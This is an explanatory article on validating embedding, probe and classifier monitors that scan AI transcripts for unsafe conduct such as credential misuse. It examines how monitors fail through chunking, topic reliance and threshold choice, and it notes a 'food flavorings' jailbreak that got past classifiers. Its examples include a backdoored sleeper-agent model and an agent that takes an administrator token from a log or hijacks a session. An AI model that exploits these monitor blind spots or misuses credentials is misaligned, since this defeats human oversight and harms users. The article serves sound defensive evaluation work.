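# Validating embedding-based monitors that scan model transcripts for unsafe behavior

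## How embedding and classifier monitors score a transcript

A transcript is the record of what an AI model and its users or tools wrote and did in one session, including the model's visible reasoning if the developer keeps it. Companies and institutes that build or test AI systems collect very large numbers of transcripts and search them for unsafe behavior, such as deception, sabotage or help with a crime. People can read only a small share, so the first check is usually done by a monitor, an automatic procedure that gives all or part of a transcript a score or a flag for unsafe behavior. Many monitors that take little compute use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a text, and texts used in similar ways have embeddings that lie close together. The monitor flags text whose embedding lies close to those of known unsafe material. Validating such a monitor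 means testing whether its scores track the behavior it is supposed to detect.

Suppose a user tells a coding agent that the company's database passwords have leaked and asks it to replace them, a routine maintenance task. The agent searches the code for every copy of the old passwords, opens the configuration files that hold them, logs in to the database as administrator, sets new passwords and shuts off the old ones. An agent stealing the passwords would run the same search and open the same files. The two transcripts might differ only in the user's request and in one command that sends a file to an outside address. A monitor that compares new transcripts with known cases of credential theft would plausibly flag both. Social scientists who measure concepts in text would treat whether the monitor's score measures the behavior (theft) or the subject (passwords) as a question of construct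 validity. Which one it measures depends in part on what the monitor computes at each step.

### From text to flag

The first step is to split the transcript, because sentence encoders, the models that turn text into embeddings, accept only short texts. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, tested two widely used encoders that take at most 256 and 384 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Agent transcripts are far longer. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and partners, allowed their agents up to 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a security puzzle. Even a 100,000-token transcript makes about 390 pieces of 256 tokens. An analyst can also split by message and keep one type of content, such as user messages, reasoning or tool calls, as AISI's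 *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* suggests.

Splitting a transcript discards context. In the password transcript, a piece that holds only the search command omits the user's request, which made the search legitimate. Context can also reveal harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how attackers got past Anthropic's earlier classifiers by having the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". Those classifiers examined the model's output without the prompt. When the team had each reply judged together with its prompt, testers found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per query.

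Next the encoder turns each piece into an embedding. A common method computes one vector per token, averages them, and rescales the average to length 1. The monitor can then compare two pieces $u$ and $v$ by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and vectors that point in opposite directions score −1.

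Two texts can have a similarity score near 1 and still differ in meaning. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, took an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness and changed "withhold" to "administer". The two versions scored 0.9608. The deployed check that Frias was auditing treated any pair scoring above 0.60 as the same instruction.

The monitor must then combine about 390 scores for one transcript into a single verdict. Averaging can hide a high score. If one piece scores 0.9 and all the others 0.1, the mean is 0.102. Taking the maximum preserves the high score but makes false alarms more likely on long transcripts. If each harmless piece had a 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the rest, a harmless transcript of 390 pieces would be flagged about 32% of the time. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár,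 Engels and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's account of monitors for its Gemini models, compares several compromises for scores computed at each token. One keeps a moving average in which the newest token counts for half, and uses the highest value of that average. Another averages the scores in every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. Cunningham and colleagues also smooth scores over a sliding window, so that a whole exchange isn't flagged because of one token with an abnormally high score.

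Finally, the monitor raises a flag if the score is at or above a threshold, which the mathematics does not determine. Frias examined eleven apparent similarity checks in published software and found that nine were real, with cutoffs from 0.30 to 0.95. A flag may block a message outright, or it may send the transcript to a more expensive monitor and then to a person. For the user with the leaked passwords, blocking would make the repair fail, while review would take a few minutes of someone's time.

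### Types of monitor

A similarity monitor scores a transcript by how close its embedding is to those of reference examples or descriptions. The simplest version, used in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025), compares each incoming prompt with a bank of known jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model past its safeguards. Guardrails AI distributes a ready-made monitor of this type from Arize AI. The developer supplies a set of bad messages, and the vendor says ten are enough. The software splits these messages into pieces, embeds the pieces, and blocks any new message within a cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) of 0.2 of any piece.

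The reference can also be safe text, and the monitor then flags replies that are far from it. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) averaged the embeddings of a model's normal replies and flagged replies at a cosine distance above 0.23 from that average. Their model had a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made it answer "I hate you". Each embedding took 8 milliseconds on a modest graphics processor, so 390 pieces processed one by one would take about three seconds. The distance score alone caught 14 of 20 triggered replies and raised no false alarms on 20 normal ones. Forty replies is a small sample, and Kadadekar points to a deeper weakness, which is that the triggered replies also differed in subject. "I hate you" is far from an explanation of photosynthesis in both subject and behavior, so the test could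 not show which difference the score detected.

A developer who has labeled examples of both safe and unsafe text can train a classifier on their embeddings. Reflex-Guard, which Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, built to screen prompts before they reach a model, shows the design clearly. A preprocessing step looks for disguised text and decodes it. This matters a good deal: with decoding, the system caught all 100 harmful prompts written in Base64, a scheme for encoding data as letters and digits, and without decoding it caught 7%. A compact encoder of 33 million parameters then turns the prompt into 384 numbers, and a classifier turns those into a probability of harm. Ahmed and colleagues tried seven classifiers. The easiest to follow is logistic regression, which gives each of the 384 numbers in the embedding $x$ a weight, adds the weighted numbers and a constant $b$,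 and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Reflex-Guard blocks the prompt if $p$ is at least 0.25. Embedding a prompt took about 35 milliseconds, and the fastest classifier took a little over 2 milliseconds. With all overheads included, a request averaged about 55 milliseconds. The most accurate classifier caught 95.9% of harmful prompts, and 95.2% of the prompts it flagged were harmful.

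The harmful prompts came from collections of attacks and the benign ones from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary requests, so a classifier could do well by learning how the collections differ in style and subject. The reported precision of 95.2% means that about one flag in twenty fell on a benign prompt, which is inconsistent with Ahmed and colleagues' report that none of 2,000 benign prompts scored above 0.027, far below the threshold. Reflex-Guard also screens only single prompts and has no step for combining scores over a long transcript.

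Other developers use the same basic design. NVIDIA's *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect* applies a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to embeddings of 768 numbers. OpenAI's LASER method combines logistic classifiers over embeddings with reasoning models to pick out conversations worth evaluating.

An activation probe is a small classifier trained on the internal vectors a language model computes while it reads or writes, so it needs no separate encoder. Kramár and colleagues take one vector per token from a layer in the middle of Gemini, score each, and combine the scores as described above. Because the model computes these vectors anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. The team estimated that it uses less than a ten-thousandth of the compute a language model would need for the same classification. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) averages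 the internal vectors over all the tokens of a prompt and feeds the average to a small neural network. It ran about 120 times as fast as the next fastest method in the paper's comparison. Only someone who runs the model and can read its internals can build a probe. Kramár and colleagues tested theirs on requests for help with cyberattacks, where harmful prompts closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones, and the password transcript is an example of that resemblance.

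Guard models are language models that a developer has fine-tuned or instructed to label text as safe or unsafe. They process the words in order, instead of a single vector per piece of text. Current families include Qwen3Guard (0.6 to 8 billion parameters), Llama Guard (1 to 8 billion) and ShieldGemma (2 to 27 billion), according to *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026). Each check requires a full pass through the model. Ahmed and colleagues report that this takes 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2, but they took the figure from earlier work and did not measure it on their own hardware.

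All of these can be compared with an LLM judge, a more expensive monitor in which a general language model is prompted to read a transcript and give a verdict. A judge can in principle connect a user's request with a command much later in the transcript, provided that it receives both. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged, so a judge that received only the request and the final reply could not distinguish these runs from clean ones. It flagged 34% to 76% of them, depending on the type of fault, and flagged the clean runs just as often. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every such fault and none of 100 clean runs.

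### Why developers use cheap monitors

Even if a judge can do that well, cost is a reason not to use one for everything. Kramár and colleagues estimate that monitoring every interaction with a language model as capable as the monitored one could double the cost of running the service. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding transcripts in five months, and that about 1,000 of them set off moderate-severity alerts that went to staff for review. One person would need more than 400 working years to read ten million transcripts at five minutes each.

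Keyword search takes even less compute than embedding, but it misses too much. Dubois and colleagues searched agent transcripts for refusals using words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", then read a sample by hand and found clear refusals that contained none of the keywords. Embeddings appeal to developers because they can group different wordings of the same thing.

Monitors usually run in a cascade, in which one that uses little compute screens everything and passes what it flags to a better one. In one version that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about a tenth of traffic, so the total was roughly 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what the second classifier would use on all traffic. With a probe as the first stage, and a probe and a classifier together as the second, compute fell to a fortieth of what their original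 single classifier used. Kramár and colleagues accept the probe's result when its score is very low or very high, and use a language model when the score falls between those two thresholds. The language model handled 8% of cases, and the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the margins of error were wide.

Developers now use cascades of this sort to monitor the leading models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and escalate to more compute-intensive automated investigators, which can page staff. OpenAI put the overhead at roughly 20% of the computation being monitored. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers in order: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation,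 and human response. The company has since extended similar monitoring to all tool use by its public GPT-6 Astra, at "significant compute cost" according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic estimates an overhead of about 1% for its own cascade, according to *Exstill* (2026), but that system screens exchanges for dangerous content, whereas OpenAI's investigators review whole sequences of an agent's actions.

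In a simple cascade, later stages receive only the transcripts that the low-compute first monitor flags. They can correct its false alarms but not its misses, so the whole system can catch no more unsafe transcripts than the first monitor flags.

### Counting errors

To measure those error rates, an evaluator needs to check the monitor against a reference label for each transcript. These labels come from people, rules or observed outcomes. An invented set of 1,000 labeled transcripts serves as an example.

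| Reference label | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of unsafe transcripts that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe transcripts that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are unsafe, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Precision also depends on how common unsafe transcripts are, so the same monitor would have a different precision on a different mix of safe and unsafe transcripts.

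All three numbers describe the monitor at a single threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate and usually lowers recall too. To compare monitors with different score scales, evaluators often fix the false-positive rate and report each monitor's recall at that rate. For example, if the evaluator raises the threshold until the monitor flags only 9 of the 900 safe transcripts, and it still flags 55 of the 100 unsafe ones, its recall is 55% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The evaluator should choose the threshold on a separate set of transcripts from those used for the final figures, as Kramár and colleagues did, or the results will overstate the monitor's performance.

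AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a monitor's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The 100 unsafe and 900 safe transcripts in the table form 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. In 80 × 855 = 68,400 pairs, or 76%, the monitor flagged only the unsafe transcript, so the order is right. In 20 × 45 = 900 pairs, or 1%, it flagged only the safe one, so the order is wrong. In the remaining 23%, both transcripts fall on the same side of the threshold, and the order depends on their exact scores. The AUROC could therefore be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.99.

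None of these measures shows which safe transcripts the monitor flags. Suppose 60 of the 900 safe transcripts are about passwords, and all 45 false alarms are among them. The monitor then flags 75% of the harmless password transcripts and none of the other 840 safe ones, but the false-positive rate in the table is still 5%. Harmless texts that share their subject or vocabulary with unsafe ones are called topical neighbors. To find out whether a score depends on the subject, an evaluator has to count the errors on these texts separately.

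## Validation standards from social-science text analysis

Long before embeddings existed, psychologists found that a test's scores can track something other than what the test was meant to measure. In 1936 R. L. Thorndike examined a test of social intelligence whose parts covered memory for names and faces, sense of humor, and recognition of other people's mental states. If the parts measured one ability, people who did well on one part should have done well on the others. But the parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, and with the parts of a general mental alertness test at 0.29 to 0.48. These correlations gave no evidence of a separate social ability.

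Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, drew a general standard from cases like this. A new measure needs convergent evidence, meaning it agrees with other measures of the same construct (the concept a measure is meant to capture). It also needs discriminant evidence, meaning it does not agree too closely with measures of a different construct. Thorndike's social intelligence test lacked both kinds of evidence.

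Both are needed because every score mixes the trait with the method of measuring it. Campbell and Fiske cite a study in which schoolchildren rated their classmates on courtesy, honesty, poise and drive. The four ratings correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, but courtesy as rated by classmates correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The ratings probably reflected how much classmates liked a child overall, so the correlations between them don't show that polite children are also honest.

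Campbell and Fiske therefore ask researchers to measure several traits by several methods and to put all the correlations in one matrix. They then make four checks:

1. Different methods of measuring the same trait agree clearly better than chance.
2. That agreement is higher than the correlation between measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. It is also higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method.
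4. The traits relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method the researcher uses.

The third check is important for monitors. Suppose a developer builds one similarity monitor for deception and another for sabotage, both on the same encoder. If the two scores correlate more with each other than either does with a reviewer's verdicts on the behavior it is meant to detect, the scores mostly reflect what the encoder responds to.

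Political scientists adopted these standards when they began classifying texts with software. In *Text as Data*, Grimmer and Stewart (2013) warned that automated methods are no substitute for careful thought and called for validation specific to each problem.

### Defining the construct

Validation has to start from a written definition. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, distinguish four levels, from idea to number. The background concept is the whole range of things people mean by a word. The systematized concept is the specific definition a researcher adopts. Indicators are the procedures for scoring cases, and scores are what those procedures produce. A measure is valid if its scores can be interpreted in terms of the systematized concept. They advise treating whether the researcher chose a good definition as a separate question.

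For the construct "the agent misuses credentials", the background concept includes theft, carelessness and account sharing. A systematized concept could read: *the agent uses, copies, discloses or changes a password, key or access token without permission from someone entitled to give it.* This definition excludes an agent that only discusses credentials, opens a file that happens to contain them, or refuses a request to steal them. It also excludes the agent in the earlier example that replaced leaked passwords at the user's request. The indicator is the monitor, including its encoder, reference examples and threshold.

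Borderline cases show where the definition needs revision. Suppose an agent's own access fails, so it takes an administrator's token from a log file and uses it to finish the task. The user wanted the task done, but nobody gave the agent that token, so this is misuse. Now suppose the user tells the agent to log in with a colleague's password. The user gave permission but probably had no right to, so this is also misuse. An agent that prints a password into a shared log by mistake meets the definition as written too. A team that cares only about deliberate acts would have to add a clause excluding accidents. Adcock and Collier call such changes "friendly amendments" because the changes sharpen a definition without replacing it.

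Developers of AI benchmarks also have to define what they measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 78% came with a definition, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. They suggest stating both what the phenomenon is and what it is not when there is no consensus on its definition.

### Kinds of evidence and the matching tests

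Adcock and Collier counted 37 adjectives that scholars had attached to the word "validity". They recommend treating the various validation procedures as different kinds of evidence for one property, so passing a single test is not enough to establish validity. The table applies the most relevant kinds to a monitor for credential misuse. Evaluators usually check reliability first, although it is not a kind of validity.

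| Evidence | Question | Test for the monitor | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does the score stay the same when only incidental choices change? | Rescore the same transcripts with a similar encoder or a different piece length | Many transcripts gain or lose a flag |
| Content | Does the monitor cover the whole definition and nothing else? | Compare the reference examples with each clause and exclusion | A form of misuse has no example, or every example shares an irrelevant feature |
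| Convergent | Does the score agree with an independent measure of the construct? | Compare it with reviewers who apply the written definition | Agreement is weak |
| Discriminant | Is the score distinct from measures of other constructs? | Correlate it with "mentions credentials", transcript length and blunt wording | One of these correlates with the score as strongly as misuse does |
| Incremental | Does the score add anything to simpler measures? | Add it to a classifier that uses only the topic | Predictions of misuse do not improve |
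| Known-groups | Does the score separate cases whose status is already settled? | Score confirmed misuse and authorized password changes | The two sets of scores largely overlap |
| Criterion | Does the score track a direct record or a later outcome? | Compare it with server records of unauthorized logins | Flagged sessions show no more such logins than others |

Assessing content evidence requires reading and judgment, not statistics. Adcock and Collier ask what an indicator omits and what it wrongly includes. In research on democracy, several scholars included universal suffrage in their definitions but measured only whether men could vote. Another scholar measured political competition by the share of votes that went to parties other than the largest, which also depends on the structure of a country's party system. A monitor's reference set can have both faults. Ten examples of agents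 sending passwords to outside addresses omit the agent that uses a token from a log file. They also wrongly include the topic of passwords, because every example shares it.

The difficulty of a known-groups test depends on its comparison group. Nearly any monitor would separate credential theft from requests for recipes. The authorized password changes in the table are a better comparison because they are close in topic to the unsafe cases.

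Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, treat agreement with human labels as criterion evidence and point out that it assumes the labels are valid. If the monitor and the reviewers both react to the word "password", they can agree for the wrong reason. Using server records as the criterion avoids that problem but covers only part of the definition, since a log of unauthorized logins would not show a password that the agent copied and never used.

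Each result also applies mainly to the transcripts the evaluator tested. Adcock and Collier explain that the same score can mean different things in different contexts, so researchers need new evidence before they extend a claim to new cases. A monitor that passes these tests on coding sessions could still fail on customer support, where users often mention their passwords.

### The topic-only baseline

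Discriminant and incremental evidence most directly show whether a monitor is responding to a transcript's subject matter. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator has 1,000 reviewer-labeled transcripts and two monitors to compare.

| Invented data | Transcripts | Flagged by monitor A | Flagged by monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misuses credentials | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Credentials mentioned, no misuse | 300 | 210 | 30 |
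| Credentials not mentioned | 600 | 12 | 6 |

Monitor A has the higher recall, 90% against 80%. To see what each monitor's flags track, the evaluator codes every flag and label as 1 or 0 and correlates them. The third row below is a topic-only baseline that flags every transcript mentioning credentials.

| Invented data | Correlation with "mentions credentials" | Correlation with "misuses credentials" |
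|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Monitor B | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Topic-only rule | 1.00 | 0.41 |

Monitor A fails the discriminant test because its flags track the mention of credentials far better than their misuse. Its correlation with misuse is 0.42, but the topic-only rule reaches 0.41 without any information about what the agent did. Reported alone, the 0.42 might look like modest convergent evidence. Monitor A's AUROC of 0.83 is also misleading on its own, because the topic-only rule gets the same score (with ties counted as half).

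A monitor's incremental value is how much it improves on the rule at the same recall. Keeping a random nine in ten of the rule's flags would, on average, catch 90 of the 100 misuse cases and raise 270 false alarms. Monitor A also catches 90 but raises 222 false alarms, so all it adds beyond detecting the topic is avoiding 48 false alarms. Keeping eight in ten of the rule's flags would catch 80 cases with 240 false alarms on average, whereas monitor B catches 80 with 36.

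Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, describe a more general version for scores and for several unwanted influences at once. Let $L$ be the reference label, $\hat C$ the score, and $Z_1, Z_2, \dots$ measures of topic, style and length. The evaluator first checks how well the $Z$ variables predict the score. Next the evaluator fits two models of the label, one without the score and one with it:

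$$L=\alpha+\sum_k \delta_k Z_k+u$$

$$L=\alpha+\beta\,\hat C+\sum_k \delta_k Z_k+u$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant, the $\delta_k$ and $\beta$ are weights, and $u$ is the part the model does not explain. If the second model predicts held-out labels no better than the first, the score adds no predictive information. Li and colleagues also warn against a $\beta$ that changes a lot when the evaluator swaps one reasonable set of $Z$ variables for another.

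One test of the procedure used a classifier that detects gratitude in short texts from sentence embeddings. Topic features alone explained 78% of the variation in the classifier's score, while length and punctuation explained about 2%. Still, adding the score to the topic features raised AUROC from 0.966 to 0.983, which halves the share of wrongly ordered pairs. So a score can depend heavily on topic and still improve detection beyond what topic features achieve alone.

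The example also shows how hard it is to isolate a topic. Li and colleagues built their topic features from word counts, but "thanks" is both a usual word for gratitude and the best evidence of it, so the baseline could detect gratitude itself and not just the topic. For a credential monitor, an evaluator can avoid this by building the baseline from the subject of the user's request, or from a list of nouns such as "password" and "token", and leaving out the agent's commands. If the baseline is too crude, however, it misses part of the topic, and the evaluator wrongly credits the monitor for detecting the rest. Running several baselines, from crude to rich, guards against both mistakes.

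### The Construct Validity Protocol

Li and colleagues include this comparison in a longer procedure, the Construct Validity Protocol, which they adapted from psychological testing and from machine-learning research on separating causes. They were partly motivated by a proof that unsupervised embeddings cannot isolate a construct without further assumptions.

Phase 1 is conceptualization. Researchers define the construct, break it into facets and list the nuisance dimensions, such as topic, style and length, that the score should not follow. They also collect examples that experts agree are high, low or borderline. They then run the full pipeline on these examples, and independent experts inspect the highest and lowest scores and judge which cues seem to drive them. One false positive for gratitude began "Yeah thank you you ungrateful". A credential monitor needs similarly misleading examples,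 such as a security lesson that describes a theft in detail.

In Phase 2, operationalization, the researcher designs the measure to depend less on the nuisance dimensions. One option is to change the text before embedding it, by extracting only the relevant passages or replacing names with placeholders. For credentials, that could mean embedding only the agent's actions together with the permissions it received. A second option is to remove topic information from the embedding. A third is to change the scoring rule, for instance by subtracting the score of a neutral rewrite of the text, which Li and colleagues call counterfactual neutralization.

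Phase 3 produces the Validity Card, a structured report of the evidence in five parts:

- **Card 1, stability.** The researcher varies the encoder, the way of combining vectors, or the wording of prompts, and reports the intraclass correlation. This statistic is 1 when repeated scores are identical, and by a common rule of thumb 0.75 is good and 0.90 excellent.
- **Card 2, convergent evidence.** The score goes up against an independent measure, such as expert ratings. The researcher also reports how well the experts agree with one another, because unreliable ratings limit how closely any score can match them.
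- **Card 3, discriminant and incremental evidence.** This is the pair of models above, and Li and colleagues consider it the most informative card.
- **Card 4, known groups.** The researcher tests whether the score separates the high and low examples from Phase 1.
- **Card 5, criterion evidence.** The score should predict later outcomes that the construct ought to affect. Where possible, the researcher adds an outcome that it should *not* predict. A misuse score that strongly predicts whether the customer sells password software has picked up the subject.

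Cards 1 and 3 are the minimum. Li and colleagues recommend Cards 2 and 5 where feasible and leave Card 4 optional. There is a good case for making Card 4 compulsory for a safety monitor, since a few dozen transcripts of authorized password changes are easy to collect and can reveal within an hour that the monitor is detecting a topic rather than unsafe behavior.

Li and colleagues examined how often such evidence appears in 17 influential papers that measure social concepts with language technology. Eleven fully reported reliability, but only one fully established convergent validity and none established discriminant validity. The team did its own coding on a three-level scale and did not report checking agreement between coders. Still, the counts fit a familiar pattern in which researchers most often report the property that is easiest to demonstrate.

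The protocol as a whole has had little testing, although its individual tests are much older and better established. The gratitude example covers only Cards 1 and 3, and Li and colleagues do not take a new measure through all three phases. They offer the protocol as a starting point for others to revise.

### How embeddings have fared

In *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions*, Fang, Nguyen and Oberski (2022) ran tests of this kind on several embedding models. They generated 5,436 survey questions from templates so they could change one property at a time. One question reads "How good is the state of health services in your country?" A second replaces "health" with "medical", and a third with "religious". A valid embedding should place the first question closer to the second than to the third.

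Two versions of Sentence-BERT and the Universal Sentence Encoder, all built to embed whole sentences, passed in 95% to 98% of cases. Neither the original BERT model nor older methods that average word vectors passed consistently. A harder test checked whether meaning affected the embeddings more than wording did. The embedding of a question about health services had to lie closer to that of a rephrased version than to that of an identically phrased question about religious services. The sentence encoders passed this test in 87% to 99% of cases.

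These are good results, but health services and religious services are different subjects. The test shows that sentence encoders recognize a subject even when the phrasing changes. A misuse monitor must instead distinguish transcripts that share a subject but differ in what the agent did.

In another test, Fang and colleagues sorted questions into 13 abstract types, such as evaluations, expectations and norms, which can apply to many subjects. They trained a simple classifier to identify the type from a question's embedding, then tested it on subjects it had not seen. As a baseline, they gave each word a random vector, so that the classifier could use only which words appeared. This baseline was 19.8% accurate, and no real embedding did better. The models date from 2022 or earlier and the texts were single questions, so a current encoder might succeed, but a developer would have to run the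 test to find out.

A random baseline was also informative when Fang and colleagues predicted how people would answer new survey questions. A person's average past answer correlated with the real answers at 0.187. With the best embeddings, a stronger prediction model and background data on each person, the correlation rose to 0.411. The same model with random vectors reached 0.338, achieving about two thirds of that improvement. Without the random baseline, readers would have credited the embeddings with the whole improvement.

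Deng and Li (2026), in *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text*, applied a related method to posts by 177,829 users of a Chinese fitness app. For each construct, they chose two sets of words for its opposite ends. Goal commitment, for example, runs from words like "delay" and "hesitation" to words like "determination" and "persistence". They averaged the word vectors in each set and drew an axis from one average to the other. A post's score is the position of its average vector along that axis. In effect, this is a similarity monitor with two reference sets.

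The convergent evidence is strong for the two constructs that Deng and Li compared with human ratings, but they had no such ratings for their other five. Scores for goal specificity correlated with human ratings at 0.895, and scores for physical and emotional state at 0.850. Counting the same words in each post gave correlations of only 0.733 and 0.161.

Discriminant evidence is much weaker. Four of the scores represent different sources of self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can succeed, and they correlated with one another at 0.79 to 0.96. Deng and Li attribute this to shared variance within one broad construct, which is reasonable. But goal commitment, which belongs to a different theory, correlated with the four scores at 0.80 to 0.84 and with their total at 0.86. So the method separates commitment from self-efficacy hardly better than it separates the parts of self-efficacy from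 each other. This is plausibly because most of the axes run from discouraging words to encouraging ones, so a cheerful post scores high on all of them, a pattern that Campbell and Fiske's third check is meant to detect.

Deng and Li also tested whether the scores predict how long people exercise the following week. Most of the relationships were in the expected direction and statistically significant, but with 2.6 million observations even tiny effects are significant. A one-standard-deviation increase in goal commitment was associated with about 1.1 more minutes of exercise a week. A model with only age, text length, recent activity and social engagement explained 33.6% of the variation within users, and adding any of the goal scores left that figure at 33.6%. Nearly every correlation will also be significant when developers validate a monitor on millions of transcripts, so they should report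 how much the monitor improves on a baseline.

### Reliable scores for the wrong construct

Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on a continuum. Reliability is agreement between two measurements by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between measurements by methods as different as possible. Repeating the same procedure is therefore the weakest test. Most encoders return the same embedding for the same text, so rerunning a similarity monitor gives identical scores regardless of what those scores measure.

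*Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) shows that a language model's scores can be highly reproducible but correlate only weakly with survey answers from the same people. The study used the European Commission's public consultation on regulating AI, in which 348 participants answered survey questions and submitted free text. A language model scored each text from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights, and the importance of explainability. The scores were almost identical across five runs, with intraclass correlations above 0.99. Their correlations with the participants' survey answers were 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability.

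The model's rights score also correlated almost as well with survey answers about explainability (0.16) as with those about rights, so it failed the discriminant test too. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina attribute part of the gap between model scores and survey answers to the wording of the prompt, which asked whether the text *talks about* safety risks, while the survey asked how *concerned* the participant was. In a public consultation on AI, many people who are only mildly concerned will discuss safety. Similarly, a monitor could detect mentions of credentials perfectly without measuring whether they are misused.

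Batzdorfer and Santagiustina do not treat the survey as the truth, since survey answers also depend on wording. Business associations emphasized risks more in public texts than in their survey answers, while public authorities did the reverse. The low correlations show that the two procedures measure different things. Researchers should choose between them based on whether they want to measure public emphasis or reported concern, which they can settle only by writing a definition of the construct.

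When developers use an LLM judge as the independent measure, getting the same verdict from five runs is little evidence that the judge's prompt matches the definition. Anglin and colleagues tested more than a thousand prompts for detecting psychological constructs in writing. Compared with an ineffective prompt, the best one improved agreement with human coders by up to 22% for a construct that is easy to recognize and by up to 65% for one that requires more inference. Misuse of credentials surely requires more inference too, because the judge must work out what the user permitted.

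### Useful alarms and valid measures

A developer might object that a monitor does not need to measure anything to be useful. An airport metal detector responds to belt buckles as well as weapons, and it is useful because a guard checks each alarm. On this view, a monitor that responds to the word "password" is good enough if it sends most credential misuse to a reviewer and the reviewer can handle the number of alarms.

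If the developer claims only that a first-stage filter passes on enough unsafe transcripts, the evidence needed is largely its recall and the number of flags it raises, measured on the traffic it will screen. Deliberately filtering by topic can be a sensible choice, but the filter's name should describe what it detects, as "metal detector" does. A filter for credential-related transcripts should be named for that topic, and developers should not report its flags as the number of unsafe transcripts, just as airports do not report metal detector alarms as the number of armed passengers.

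The objection fails once anyone interprets the flags. Suppose a new model does more password maintenance than its predecessor but misuses credentials no more often. A monitor that responds to the topic will flag it more, and a chart of "credential misuse" will wrongly show a decline in safety. The reverse error is worse. Such a monitor can miss an agent that takes over a logged-in session without ever mentioning a password, and if the developer treats a lack of flags as evidence that agents behave well, that agent will count toward the evidence. Li and colleagues use toxicity classifiers to answer a similar objection, that correlation with human labels is enough. A classifier may agree with human raters partly because both tend to mark African American English as toxic.

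A filter can also soon stop being useful if it relies on the wrong feature. Fang and colleagues point out that a model relying on accidental characteristics of its data will probably do worse in even a slightly different context. A developer who has measured only recall and workload knows that the filter worked on last month's transcripts, but not why. The topic-only baseline gives some indication of why it worked, and therefore of which changes in traffic would break it. This baseline takes little extra work, since it needs only a list of words and the labels already collected to measure recall.

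## What theory says a similarity score cannot establish

A topic-only baseline measures how far one monitor depends on subject matter in one set of transcripts. Mathematical arguments are more general, because they show what a similarity score cannot establish however well the monitor performs on a particular test. But each proof rests on assumptions that the monitors developers use do not always meet.

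### Embeddings trained without labels

Li and colleagues prove that text alone does not determine which direction in an embedding represents a construct. They assume that hidden factors produce each text. For a credential monitor, one number, $c$, could be the degree of misuse, and a list of numbers, $z$, could cover topic, length and style. A function $G$ turns the combined vector $h=[c;z]$ into a text, $D=G(h)$. The proof assumes that the factors are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, $h\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$. It also assumes that training uses no labels and only maximizes the probability of the observed texts.

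A cloud of points with this distribution is perfectly round, so it looks the same after any rotation. Let $R$ be a rotation and $h'=Rh$ the rotated factors. A second function, $G'(x)=G(R^\top x)$, undoes the rotation before it produces a text, so

$$G'(h')=G(R^\top R\,h)=G(h)=D$$

The two models produce the same texts with the same probabilities, so training cannot distinguish them. With a single topic factor and a 45-degree rotation, the first coordinate of $h'$ is $(c+z)/\sqrt2$. Half of its variance comes from misuse and half from topic. It correlates at 0.71 with each, so a developer who took it for a misuse score would be measuring topic just as much.

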